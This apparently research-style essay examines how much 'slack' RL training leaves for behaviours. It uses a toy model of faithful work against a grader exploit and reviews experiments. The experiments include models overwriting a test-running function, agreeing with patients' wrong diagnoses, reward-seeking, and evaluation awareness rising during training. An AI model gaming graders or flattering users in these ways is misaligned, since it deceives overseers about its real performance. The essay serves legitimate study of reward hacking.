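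Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward independently of the attribute. These conditions seem reasonable for typing errors but less so for rambling. A rewrite that removes a digression may also remove a useful example, and the second rewrite may not restore it.

For a habit that affects how the model reaches its answer, we have to change the model's behaviour during the rollout. A prompt can do this, but seldom completely. Suppose an instruction to be brief reduces rambling from 50% of rollouts to 10%, and the success rate rises from 60% to 62%. If the instruction affects success only by reducing rambling, the full gap in success rate between always and never rambling is 2/0.4, or five points. The instruction may also discourage useful checking, in which case this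 estimate is too low. Partial suppression also means the developer has to detect a change of two points instead of five, which takes about 9,800 rollouts per arm rather than 1,570.

Steering changes the model's internal activations instead. SteerRM, a steering method for reward models, suppresses the features that represent Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites SteerRM's strongest main result. A reward model's accuracy rose by 10.3 points on pairs of answers where the worse one had the richer style, and fell by 5.5 points where the better one did. The reward model had evidently been rewarding formatting. The same technique could suppress a habit in a policy, but a feature that represents the habit may also serve other functions.

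The developer can also train the habit out of a copy of the model. This comes closest to what training would do, but it is also the most likely to change other behaviours. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers by reweighting 74,508 training pairs and retraining. On pairs where the worse answer had the richer style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, as intended.

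On safety prompts that the model should answer, however, accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2% on pairs where the better answer had the richer style. A good response to such a prompt is a full answer and a bad one is often a short refusal, so weakening the preference for length also weakened the preference for answering. The researchers traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs with short refusals and confirmed this with an ablation. An estimate of the effect of a preference for length alone, based on this experiment, would therefore have included much of the effect of a preference for refusals.

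### Influence functions

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a change without producing any new rollouts. An influence function gives each training example x the score

g_bᵀ H⁻¹ g_x,

where g_x is the gradient of the loss on that example and g_b is the gradient of whatever we want to explain. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves as the weights move. The score approximates the effect of giving the example slightly more weight in training. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies this to any behaviour that we can express as a differentiable function of the weights. "Rambling" would first have to become a number, such as the log-probability of certain rambling transcripts, and the scores would depend on the choice of transcripts.

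Influence functions trace a behaviour back to training examples, whereas slack concerns the pressure that reward puts on a behaviour. To get from one to the other, we can replace g_x with the gradient of expected reward. A habit controlled by a single logit is simple enough to work out. The gradient of its frequency is p(1 − p), and the gradient of expected reward is −p(1 − p)Δ. If we measure curvature by the Fisher information, which describes how fast the output probabilities change and equals p(1 − p) here, the score is

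p(1 − p) × 1/[p(1 − p)] × (−p(1 − p)Δ) = −p(1 − p)Δ.

This is the covariance again. In this simple case, the gradient method gives the current pressure on the habit, and we need to divide it by p(1 − p) to recover Δ.

A large model has too many weights for researchers to write out H in full, so they approximate it. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients enough to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights. On GPT2-small, they could compare their method's predictions with models retrained on parts of the data, but repeating that check with 70 billion weights would take too much compute.

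*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats influence in neural networks as the response to giving a sentence more weight. Even a correct influence score is easy to misread as a direct prediction of what retraining without that sentence would do.

The approximation to H may also be poor. Li and colleagues, like others who work at this scale, treat each layer's curvature separately. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested that assumption on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, with and without the interactions between layers. Leaving the interactions out gave an average error 94% as large as the correct result. In a fine-tuned coding model with 1.3 billion weights, the approximate result pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the correct one. The test used random vectors rather than the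 gradients of examples, so it doesn't measure the error in influence scores, but it is a reason to distrust scores that nobody has checked by retraining.

### Curvature, volume and susceptibility

Other researchers study the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of all the weights. When the gradient is zero, moving the weights by a small vector v changes the loss by about ½ vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The training data constrain the weights tightly in directions of high curvature, while the weights can move in flat directions with little effect on the loss.

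Granziol and Juarev estimated the distribution of curvatures for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, using only ten iterations of their method and 64-token passages from a public collection of Wikipedia text. Some curvatures were large and negative, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on those passages. This isn't clear evidence of slack. The researchers call the result only indicative because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on.

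Curvature describes a flat direction only to second order. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much room there is around the trained weights as a whole. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the trained model's loss shrinks like

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

If the data determine all d weights, so that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, λ is d/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a simple exception with two weights, u and v, and the loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with low loss form a strip and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 100 then shrinks the volume of low-loss settings by a factor of 10, compared with a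 factor of 100 if the data determined both weights.

To estimate λ, researchers take noisy gradient steps from the trained weights, with a pull back towards those weights, and record how much the loss rises on average. The average is higher when the data constrain more directions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Nobody knows the true value of λ for large transformers, so they checked the estimates against how far they could compress each model before its loss rose too much. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. The true value is known for certain deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, and *From Global to Local* (2025) uses these networks to compare sampling methods.

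Ji and colleagues raise a serious doubt about such estimates in pretrained language models. With the standard settings, the sampling moves each weight by several times its size and changes the model's predictions, so the samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained model. If the pull back towards the trained weights is strong enough to prevent this, the data have almost no influence on the samples.

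Most of this work concerns a prediction loss, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses regret instead, which makes the coefficient more relevant to RL. With regret, the coefficient would describe how much room the weights have before expected reward falls by a given amount. This resembles slack, except that it counts weight settings instead of behaviours.

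Susceptibilities come closer to a particular behaviour. They use the same kind of sampling, but record a chosen quantity φ along with the loss on each training example. The susceptibility of φ to example x is

χ_x(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L),

where ℓ_x is the loss on the example and L is the average loss. If it is positive, giving the example more weight raises φ. This covariance runs across slightly different versions of the model, while p(1 − p)Δ comes from a covariance across rollouts of a single model. Early work such as *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to study the internal structure of small language models. Wang and colleagues calculated them for a reward model with nine billion weights and used them to choose the new weights for its training pairs.

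The largest published estimates appear to be these.

| Measure | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Apertus, 70 billion weights | Li and colleagues |
| Distribution of curvatures | OpenAI's open-weight model, 120 billion | Granziol and Juarev |
| Local learning coefficient | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Urdshals and colleagues |
| Susceptibilities | Gemma 2 reward model, 9 billion | Wang and colleagues |

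### A flat direction is not the same as a harmless behaviour

A direction in the landscape can be flat because moving along it leaves every output unchanged, as in the example with u and v. The model then behaves the same way at every point along that direction, so we can't infer from its flatness how much reward any habit would lose. A flat landscape therefore doesn't establish that training leaves room for many behaviours.

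A direction can also be flat because the model rarely shows the behaviour it controls. For a habit controlled by a single logit, the size of the curvature of expected reward is

Δ × p(1 − p) × |1 − 2p|.

If a habit lowers a rollout's reward by 0.2 and appears in one rollout in a thousand, the curvature along the direction that controls it is about 0.0002. If a habit lowers the reward by 0.01 and appears in one rollout in ten, the curvature is about 0.0007. The second direction has more than three times the curvature of the first, although its habit lowers a rollout's reward by only a twentieth as much.

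The opposite error is also possible. Two ways of doing a task may earn the same reward even though every path through weight space between them passes through models that do the task badly. Every direction away from the trained model would then be steep, but the reward gap between the two behaviours would be zero. Curvature and λ describe only the region near the trained weights, and a different behaviour may lie well outside it.

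Ji and colleagues tested how closely local geometry follows function in Pythia-1B, on the task of predicting the correct closing bracket. They first identified the components that did the task by disabling parts of the model and observing the effect on its predictions. They then measured the curvature associated with each of 144 components at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in how much the predictions depended on it (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. They point out that geometry alone cannot identify which computation has changed. They could interpret the curvature only because the task was simple enough to find the relevant components by experiment first.

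## Do the four measures agree about the same training run?

Nobody can properly take all four measurements on one training run of a large model, because nobody knows the best policy and changing one behaviour tends to disturb others. A model with only three possible actions avoids both problems. In July 2026, Geodesic Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Cambridge, UK, published a toy model of how the training a model receives before RL affects what RL then does to it. One of its examples, about whether RL favours honest work or cheating, is simple enough that all four measures can be calculated.

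### Faithful work against an exploit

The model can work faithfully on a task, use an exploit that fools the grader, or fail. Geodesic supposes that the model can solve 80% of the tasks faithfully and that the exploit always works. Faithful work therefore earns 0.8 on average, the exploit earns 1 and failure earns 0.

As in the earlier model of two behaviours, each action i has a logit z_i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities w_i. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward J, each logit changes at the rate

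dz_i/ds = w_i (r_i − J),

where r_i is the action's reward and s is again learning rate times steps. A common action with a modest advantage over the average can therefore gain faster than a rare action with a large one.

Suppose a run starts with 80% failure, 19.1% faithful work and 0.9% exploit, so that expected reward is 0.162. The logit for faithful work rises at 0.191 × 0.638, or 0.122, and the logit for the exploit rises at 0.009 × 0.838, or 0.0075. The logit for faithful work therefore rises about sixteen times as fast, although faithful work earns less reward.

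In Geodesic's simulations with the exact gradient, the model learns the exploit when faithful work and the exploit start with equal probabilities, but it learns faithful work first when the exploit starts out rare enough. With failure at 80%, the update rule implies that faithful work initially gains probability relative to the exploit if it is more than about 1.3 times as common. This advantage is temporary because the exact gradient eventually removes every action except the one with the highest reward.

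The starting probabilities matter even more when two actions earn the same reward. In Geodesic's simulations, the one that starts out more common eventually dominates. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that ordinary training keeps increasing the ratio of the more common behaviour to an equally good but less common one, as long as some worse behaviour exists. With the natural gradient, the ratio would stay the same.

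### What small batches change

Geodesic also simulated training on sampled rollouts with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with those of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Twenty runs started with equal chances of two equally rewarded actions and ended with different chances, depending on what they sampled early. The differences were smaller with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

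With faithful work and the exploit, too, the final policies varied widely from some starting points. Even where the exact gradient led to faithful work within the length of the run, a sampled run sometimes found the exploit early and then learned it.

Batch size has this effect because a single exploit changes the model more when the group is small. If one rollout in a group of m uses the exploit and the rest are faithful, the update raises the log-odds of the exploit against faithful work by 0.4η/m, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20, one exploit in a group of eight multiplies its odds by about 2.7. In a group of 800, one exploit raises its odds by only 1%, but exploits turn up a hundred times as often. The average change per step is the same, but with the small group, one lucky sample can make the model much more likely to sample the exploit again.

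If 0.1% of rollouts contain the exploit and 0.05% fail, about 99% of groups of eight contain only faithful work and so produce no update.

### Four readings on the plateau

Geodesic did not apply the four measures to its model, but they can be calculated from the model's rewards and update rule. A method from the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues gives the path of the run almost exactly. They replace each logit z_i with v_i = e^(−z_i). The difference between two actions' values of v then changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, and the sum of the logits stays constant.

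In the run that starts with 0.9% exploit, expected reward climbs to 0.79 within about 60 units of updating. After 1,390 units, faithful work makes up 99.8% of rollouts, the exploit about 0.1% and failure about 0.05%. The exploit is less than an eighth as common as at the start, even though it earns the most reward.

The policy earns 0.8 and the exploit would earn 1, so the reward forgone is about 0.2. The best honest policy also earns 0.8, so nearly all of the forgone reward could come only from cheating.

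The reward curve, by contrast, is almost flat. Expected reward rises by only 0.0002 over the next 1,000 units, so a developer would probably call the run converged, and a ceiling fitted to the curve would be about 0.8. With unlimited training, however, the policy would approach a reward of 1, so the true distance from convergence is also 0.2.

Always using the exploit would earn 0.2 more reward than never using it. Its behaviour sensitivity is −0.2, negative by convention because the exploit adds reward, but only the size matters here. The exploit's covariance with reward is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.0002, so the large reward gap puts very little pressure on the policy.

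### How long does the plateau last?

If no failures remained, only faithful work and the exploit would be left, and the earlier formula for two behaviours would apply. The exploit would then take about 2,530 units to rise from 0.1% to 50%, but only 270 to rise from 1% to 50%. With the natural gradient, the figures are about 35 and 23. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% therefore makes the rise take about nine times as long in the first case, but only about 1.5 times as long with the natural gradient.

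The few remaining failures lengthen the plateau further. When the exploit's share h and the failure share f are both small, the log-odds of the exploit against faithful work change at a rate of about

0.4h − 0.8f.

The first term comes from the exploit's higher reward. The second comes from failures, which lower the average reward and so strengthen faithful work by making it better in comparison. The exploit's share grows only once it is more than twice the share of failures. In this run, that happens at about 1,390 units, when the exploit is rarest. The exploit reaches 50% at about 5,360 units.

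For most of that time, the reward curve barely reflects what is happening. Expected reward stays within 0.01 of 0.8 from about 60 units until about 5,290. The exploit then goes from 5% to 99% of rollouts in about 330 units. Geodesic suggests trying something similar in an interactive version of its model, where a run that seems to have settled on faithful work will often turn sharply towards the exploit if the user adds more steps.

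RL theorists call the underlying problem the softmax gravity well. *Demystify the Gravity Well in the Optimization Landscape (Student Abstract)* reviews a lower bound on the time a learner needs to escape one. A flat stretch like this is therefore a known hazard of softmax policies and can occur without any exploit.

The table gives the readings at the start of the run, on the plateau, and when the exploit reaches 99%.

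| Reading | Start | Plateau | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faithful work | 19.1% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Share of exploit | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Reward forgone | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Amount of updating | 0 | 1,390 | 5,620 |
| Distance from convergence | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Reward gained in the next 1,000 units | 0.64 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Reward gap between always and never using the exploit | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
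| Covariance of exploit with reward | 0.0075 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |

The reward gap changes during the run because it depends on what the model does when it doesn't use the exploit. At the start the model mostly fails in those cases, and later it mostly does the work faithfully. If the exploit is compared only with faithful work, the gap is always 0.2.

### Where the readings come apart

Reward forgone measures how much more the best policy would earn, but not how soon training might find it. If the exploit's share were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, reward forgone would still be 0.2, but without any failures the exploit would take about 2.5 million units to reach 50%, rather than 2,530.

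The amount of updating measures how much opportunity training has had to act on differences in reward, but by itself it can make a run look much stricter than it was. After 1,390 units, the smallest gap that would take a worse behaviour from 50% to 1% is 54/1,390, or about 0.04. Faithful work is 0.2 worse than the exploit, yet it makes up nearly all the rollouts. The 0.04 estimate fails here because it applies to a better behaviour that starts at 50%. If the better behaviour starts at 0.1%, the smallest gap that would bring it to 50% in the same time is about 0.36. The actual gap of 0.2 is smaller than that, which is consistent with faithful work surviving.

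Updating can also continue for a long time without changing the outputs much. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 1.6 nats at both 1,390 and 5,290 units. As a measure of the amount of updating, KL would show almost none between those points, even though the exploit's share rose from 0.1% to 5% and the exploit was about to take over.

Distance from convergence equals reward forgone in this model only because unlimited training always reaches the best policy. If the starting probability of the exploit were exactly zero, the best policy would still earn 1, but training would approach 0.8. On the plateau, reward forgone would then be 0.2 and distance from convergence would be almost zero. If the starting probability were tiny but above zero, the true distance would be 0.2 again, although the two cases would be indistinguishable in a run of ordinary length.

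The practical version of this measure includes only the gain a developer can expect from a little more training. On the plateau, this gain is a thousand times smaller than the true distance. It is even smaller than at the end of the run, when training has almost finished. A flat curve is reasonable evidence that the next few steps will change little, but in this run it is poor evidence that faithful work will last.

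The exploit's reward gap and its covariance with reward also differ by a factor of a thousand on the plateau. The gap measures how much more reward the exploit earns than faithful work, and the covariance measures how strongly training is currently reinforcing the exploit. Someone who measured only the covariance might conclude that the exploit hardly matters, while someone who measured only the gap might expect faithful work to disappear quickly.

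The gap, the exploit's current share and the share of failures are the most useful measurements for predicting how long faithful work will survive. Together with the update rule, they are enough to calculate the rest of the run. In Carlsmith's terms, whether this run has slack depends on when training stops. Stopping at 1,390 units, or even at 5,000, leaves room for a policy that earns 0.2 less than the maximum, but unlimited training does not.

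All four measures can also agree and still miss an important difference. In another version of the toy model, Geodesic replaced the actions with patterns of reasoning. One pattern fails at the task, and the other two, which Geodesic calls aligned and misaligned, do equally well in training. Outside training, the aligned pattern still completes the task and the misaligned one usually does not. Three runs began with different mixtures of these two patterns, and their actions during training were indistinguishable. Only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well afterwards. Reward forgone, the number of updates and distance from convergence would be the same for all three runs, and the reward gap between the two successful patterns is zero, as it was between the coin-seeker and the gold-seeker. Unlike in that example, training here amplifies whichever pattern had a head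 start.

### How far does the toy model carry over?

Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition and writes that they "definitely aren't proof" that language models will show the same effects. It used three actions mainly because they can be displayed on a triangle. A language model can produce a vast number of outputs, and Geodesic leaves open how long a worse behaviour can stay dominant when there are many alternatives. The toy model also has only one task. In a real run, an exploit that is rare on one kind of task may be common on another, and updates from the task where it is common could make it more common where it is rare.

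The rewards are also simpler than real ones. Every faithful attempt earns exactly 0.8 in the sampled simulations, whereas a real grader might give 1 to four attempts in five and 0 to the rest. That would add noise to every update and make the exploit's advantage of 0.2 harder to detect.

The dependence on the softmax form is probably the most serious limitation. With the natural gradient and the same starting probabilities, the exploit would never become rarer. It would overtake faithful work after about 15 units, so there would be no long plateau. Language models share their weights across outputs, so their training may not match either version. Geodesic also raises the question of how well its conclusions would hold under a different form.

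Some evidence suggests that a similar equation describes real RL. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the training of an open-weight language model with 501 billion weights. For RL with GRPO, Reflection AI models the log-odds of a behaviour with the same factor w(1 − w) as the two-behaviour formula, but measures the reward gap in units of the standard deviation of reward within a group of rollouts. In a related equation, expected reward rises in proportion to that standard deviation.

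The company fitted one constant to a single run and used the reward equation to predict gains in 318 runs from measurements at each run's first step. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the pass@k ceiling. These are the company's own figures, and they mostly support the equation for reward. They don't test whether a behaviour that has fallen to 0.1% would stay rare for thousands of units and then take over.

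## Do the measures predict which behaviours survive training?

In the toy models, reward gaps determine which behaviour eventually dominates, and the starting shares and the amount of updating determine how soon. Language models are more complicated, and researchers have only begun to test such predictions on them.

### Alice and Bob

The cleanest test is the Alice and Bob experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which RL on questions labelled A almost eliminated Bob, the policy that refuses those questions. They first trained both policies into Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, by fine-tuning it on 1,500 transcripts. These came from 375 multiple-choice questions, each labelled once as A and once as B, with one answer from Alice and one from Bob for each version. Every answer began with a name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was following.

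RL on 480 prompts labelled A raised accuracy on A-questions from 0.40 to 0.63, averaged over five random seeds. Accuracy on B-questions fell from 0.40 to zero because Alice refuses them. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. After training on B-questions instead, the model behaved like Bob.

Alice's share rose from about a half to almost one, so accuracy on A-questions should have roughly doubled, but it did not. The researchers attribute this to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token and a slight preference for one name becomes a certainty. In a preliminary repeat at temperature 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

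The result fits the proof that lower-reward policies eventually disappear, but Alice's lead of about 0.6 is very large. A version with 20 policies was a harder test. Each policy answered questions with three of six labels and refused the rest, and RL used only the labels A, D and F. One policy answered all three, and nine others answered two of them, so those nine would have earned only about 0.2 less. No policy dominated at the start, but after RL on 4,800 prompts the model followed the best one almost every time.

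Another experiment tested their result that the more common of two equally good policies gains on the other. It used three policies, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The researchers mixed them in the ratio 80:15:5 and ran RL on questions dated 2025, which both the 2025 and the 2026 policy answer. The 2025 policy rose to 81%, which left at most 19% for the 2026 policy. Its lead over the 2026 policy therefore grew from about three to one to more than four to one. The researchers then ran RL on 2026 questions, which only the 2026 policy answers, and that policy rose to 96%.

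These experiments are good evidence that reward gaps on the training tasks predict which of several ready-made policies training will select. The policies were synthetic, though, and probably easier to switch between than ordinary behaviours. The experiments also do not show whether a gap of 0.01 would have had the same effect as a gap of 0.2.

### When the reward gap changes during training

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, presents a toy model of when RL produces reward-seeking, which is a habit of reasoning about how to get reward across many environments (training tasks, each with its own grader). In every rollout, the model being trained either reasons about reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice. In the post's terms, the skill gap is the difference between the two rates, and learnability is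 how fast a rate improves.

The reward gap between the two approaches can therefore change sign during the run. Suppose task-specific work starts with a 50% success rate that rises by 0.02 percentage points per step, while reasoning about reward starts at 40% and rises by 0.1 points per step. Reasoning about reward catches up after 125 steps. With the natural gradient, it would regain its original share after 250 steps and then keep growing, so a prediction based only on the initial gap would be wrong. In the post's model, each approach also improves faster the more it is used, so the one that starts behind may never catch up.

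Whether a behaviour survives training also depends on how well it transfers between environments. A trick for sorting lists mostly helps with lists, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards might help in any environment that has a grader. If reward-seeking has an average advantage and transfers at least as well as specific skills, adding environments makes it more likely to outcompete them. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to do this when it was rarer at the start. A reward gap measured in one environment could therefore miss most of the pressure on a habit.

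One commenter wanted the post's model to include how hard a skill is to learn. They argued that if reward-seeking replaced many separate skills, it could reach the same performance with less learning and should become dominant however rare it was at first. If it only worked on top of those skills, there would be little training pressure to develop it. Another commenter thought it quite plausible that specific drives make the best strategies easier to learn, which would remove reward-seeking's advantage. A third argued that the post blurs the difference between planning ahead and treating the grading process as something the AI could change.

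The objection about cost matters most for slack, because a cost would change the reward gap that the model relies on. The post also acknowledges that some of its assumptions are probably unrealistic, including that practice at the task itself does not improve the reward-seeking approach. It proposes fine-tuning a language model to have a known skill gap, then checking whether RL follows the predicted curves.

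### Experiments that set the value of a trait

An ideal test of slack would make a trait reduce reward by a small, known amount, such as one percentage point, and track the trait's frequency through RL. No published experiment appears to do exactly this. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, come closest. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, which determined how much reward a model would earn by copying it.

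After 100 updates, they tested whether the model followed wrong suggestions. The two middle columns of this table are calculated from their design.

| Suggestions correct in training | Reward for copying | Advantage over guessing | Followed wrong suggestions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.15 | Hardly at all |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 | Hardly at all |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | Almost always |
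| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | Almost always |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.65 | Almost always |

The advantage over guessing predicts all five outcomes. A comparison with the best possible policy would have been misleading, because a model copying suggestions that are right half the time earns only half the reward it would get by solving every problem. The model was small and allowed only 16 tokens per answer, so it was presumably much closer to guessing than to solving every problem. A reward gap is useful for prediction when it compares a behaviour with what the model would otherwise do.

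The 10% condition may also show some slack. A model that avoided the suggested option and guessed among the other three would be right 30% of the time, 5 percentage points more than if it guessed among all four. The model didn't learn to avoid the suggestion. Perhaps 100 updates were too few to learn from such a small difference, but a model that had learned the arithmetic would also have ignored the suggestions.

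Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found something similar with medical questions. Each patient suggested a diagnosis, which was right half the time. Qwen3-4B received a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. It learned to agree with mistaken patients. The researchers call this strategy suboptimal because a correct answer would have doubled the reward. But a model that always agreed would average 0.75, and a model that ignored the suggestions would have to be right about three quarters of the time to match that. Agreeing may well have been the best policy available to a model with weak medical knowledge.

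Other researchers instil a trait and then test whether it survives different training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that received RL for beneficial traits and then harmful fine-tuning. On two health evaluations, its scores fell by 0.07 less than those of a model without any RL, and on three broader evaluations they fell by 0.26 less. The researchers call this result preliminary and note that RL of any kind might have had the same effect. They also didn't measure how much reward the model lost because of the traits, so we can't infer how large a reward gap the traits could survive.

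*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a more relevant experiment, in which a model first learns from human feedback on its conduct and is then rewarded only for completing tasks. In the paper's theoretical model, a disposition learned from n observations takes about n contrary observations to reverse, but the median number of decisions to the first violation grows only as √(2n ln 2), which is about 118 for n = 10,000. A disposition could therefore begin to fail long before training had removed it, so the experiment would need to record how often the disposition appears as well as when it first fails.

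### Traits that spread without earning reward

A trait can also become more common when its behaviour sensitivity is zero. Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy rewarded only for the quality of its actions. They added a trait that had no effect on reward but was more common among either good actions or bad ones. The trait spread in the first case and declined in the second. They call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation is the same covariance identity that *HarnessMDP* relies on, with each response weighted by ω, its probability after the update divided by its probability before.

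In the arithmetic experiment, the sum of these covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in how often the model followed suggestions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ω can be calculated only after the update. The equation is also an identity, so any mismatch must come from sampling error. The researchers describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

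Another of their experiments was closer to a forecast. Before running RL on school mathematics problems, they chose 15 internal features of a two-billion-weight model according to how strongly each correlated with correct answers. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the uncorrelated ones ended close to where they began. The features' activity levelled off after three to five updates, although accuracy kept rising. The initial correlation predicted the direction of each change much better than its size.

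Hitchhiking makes it hard to interpret a trait's rise during a large RL run. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an RL run. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It might have earned reward by helping the model work out the grader's criteria, or it might have spread because it accompanied better reasoning. RL changed many of the model's abilities at once, and we can't tell from the reported rise how much reward was due to awareness, so we can't use it to infer how small a reward gap could affect behaviour in that run.

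### Forecasting when cheating takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the course of RL runs. They collected 325 runs on programming problems with loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half the rollouts cheated. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach this point sooner. With the same starting model, the timing varied greatly with the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the problems. It also varied between repeats of the same recipe. A behaviour's initial share and its reward are therefore not enough to predict when it will take over.

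Their simulator tracks how likely the model is to solve each problem correctly, cheat or do something else. It also estimates how a reward for an answer to one problem changes behaviour on the others, which is the kind of transfer that *Physics of RL* describes. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict the median takeover step for eight new recipes on a model with four billion. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, presumably because so few runs give a noisy median.

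I think this is the best evidence that starting shares and a model of the updates can forecast a behaviour in a real language model. But the forecasts covered the same pool of problems as the reference runs, and the researchers knew what cheating looked like. Cheating also earned full reward on problems that the model often failed, so the reward gap was large. To forecast a subtle habit, researchers would first have to recognise it reliably in the reference runs.

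### Do hard tasks leave room for good behaviour?

Developers often run RL on tasks that the model usually fails, because it has little left to learn from tasks it always solves. According to an argument that circulated in August 2026, this kind of training removes the slack that good behaviour needs. The argument is that a model at the edge of its competence can succeed only by devoting all its effort to its score, and that honesty or attention to the user's intentions makes success less likely. The suggested remedy is to train on easier tasks and accept a slightly weaker model.

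Wong and colleagues have the most direct evidence. In their programming environment, Qwen3-4B could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. They trained it ten times on each set of problems. On a hard set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, cheating took over in every run without a monitor. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, cheating took over in 60% of runs, on average about 70 steps later.

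Easier tasks helped, but I doubt that slack was the reason. Cheating earned three points, the same as a correct solution. Honest attempts averaged about 0.6 points on the hard set and 1.5 on the easy set, so the advantage of cheating fell from 2.4 points to 1.5. The easy set probably also increased the pressure to solve problems honestly, because pass-or-fail rewards vary most, and so give the strongest signal, when the model succeeds about half the time.

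GRPO increases the difference. If a single cheating attempt is the only success in a group of 16, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If eight honest attempts also succeed, its reward is 0.9 above, and the update also reinforces the honest attempts. *Kevin* (2025), about a model trained to write code for graphics processors, gives the same explanation for cheating in early experiments with small models. The developers switched to a more capable base model to prevent it, but some cheating remained.

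Other results are harder to interpret. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five finished models it tested cheated more as puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also finds more cheating on harder tasks, and more among models trained with RL. Neither result shows that training on hard tasks caused the cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) finds less cheating on a harder programming benchmark than on an easier one, and suggests that cheating was itself more difficult there.

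The remedy may also depend on the order of the tasks. When Deng and colleagues put easy problems first, cheating took over sooner than with many other orders. They suggest that this left the hard problems concentrated late in training, when few honest solutions competed with cheating. A developer who added easy problems only at the beginning might therefore gain nothing.

### More slack or less?

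Carlsmith leans towards less slack because it would make the resulting model easier to predict. In his example, a model is trained to help people with science. A general drive to satisfy its curiosity would sometimes distract it from helping, so the drive would be less likely to survive low-slack training. He thinks the best argument for counting on slack to produce good goals is that a policy such as "just be honest" may be simpler or more natural than the alternatives, but he is wary of relying on that.

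The experiments partly support him. RL made Alice almost certain to win on A-questions, but her refusals on B-questions also survived, even though they had no effect on reward. The outcome on the hard programming set was predictable too, because every run without a monitor ended in cheating. A developer who knows about the loophole can use that prediction to fix the grader, but otherwise less slack only makes the cheating more certain.

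Training against a flawed grader can eliminate honest work. But the programming experiment suggests that honest work survived because it earned reward more often, and extra slack would protect rambling or laziness just as much as honest work. I would therefore reduce slack where the grader rewards what the developers want. Elsewhere, I would fix the grader or choose tasks on which honest work often succeeds.

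A direct test would keep the tasks and rewards fixed and change only the amount of training. Wong and colleagues came close when they extended their runs on the easier programming problems from 400 to 800 steps. The rates of cheating and of correct solutions barely changed. This could be because honest work was stable in the runs where it had survived, or because the exploit was so rare that another 400 steps gave it little chance to spread, as on the plateau in Geodesic's toy model.

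## Which measures could be estimated for a frontier model?

Wong and colleagues could train their small model for another 400 steps to check whether honest work lasted. Normally, only the company that trained a frontier model can do this with it, because the company has the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the rollouts with their rewards, the optimizer settings and the computers for further training. Outsiders can usually only send prompts to the finished model and receive its answers through an API.

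### What each measure requires

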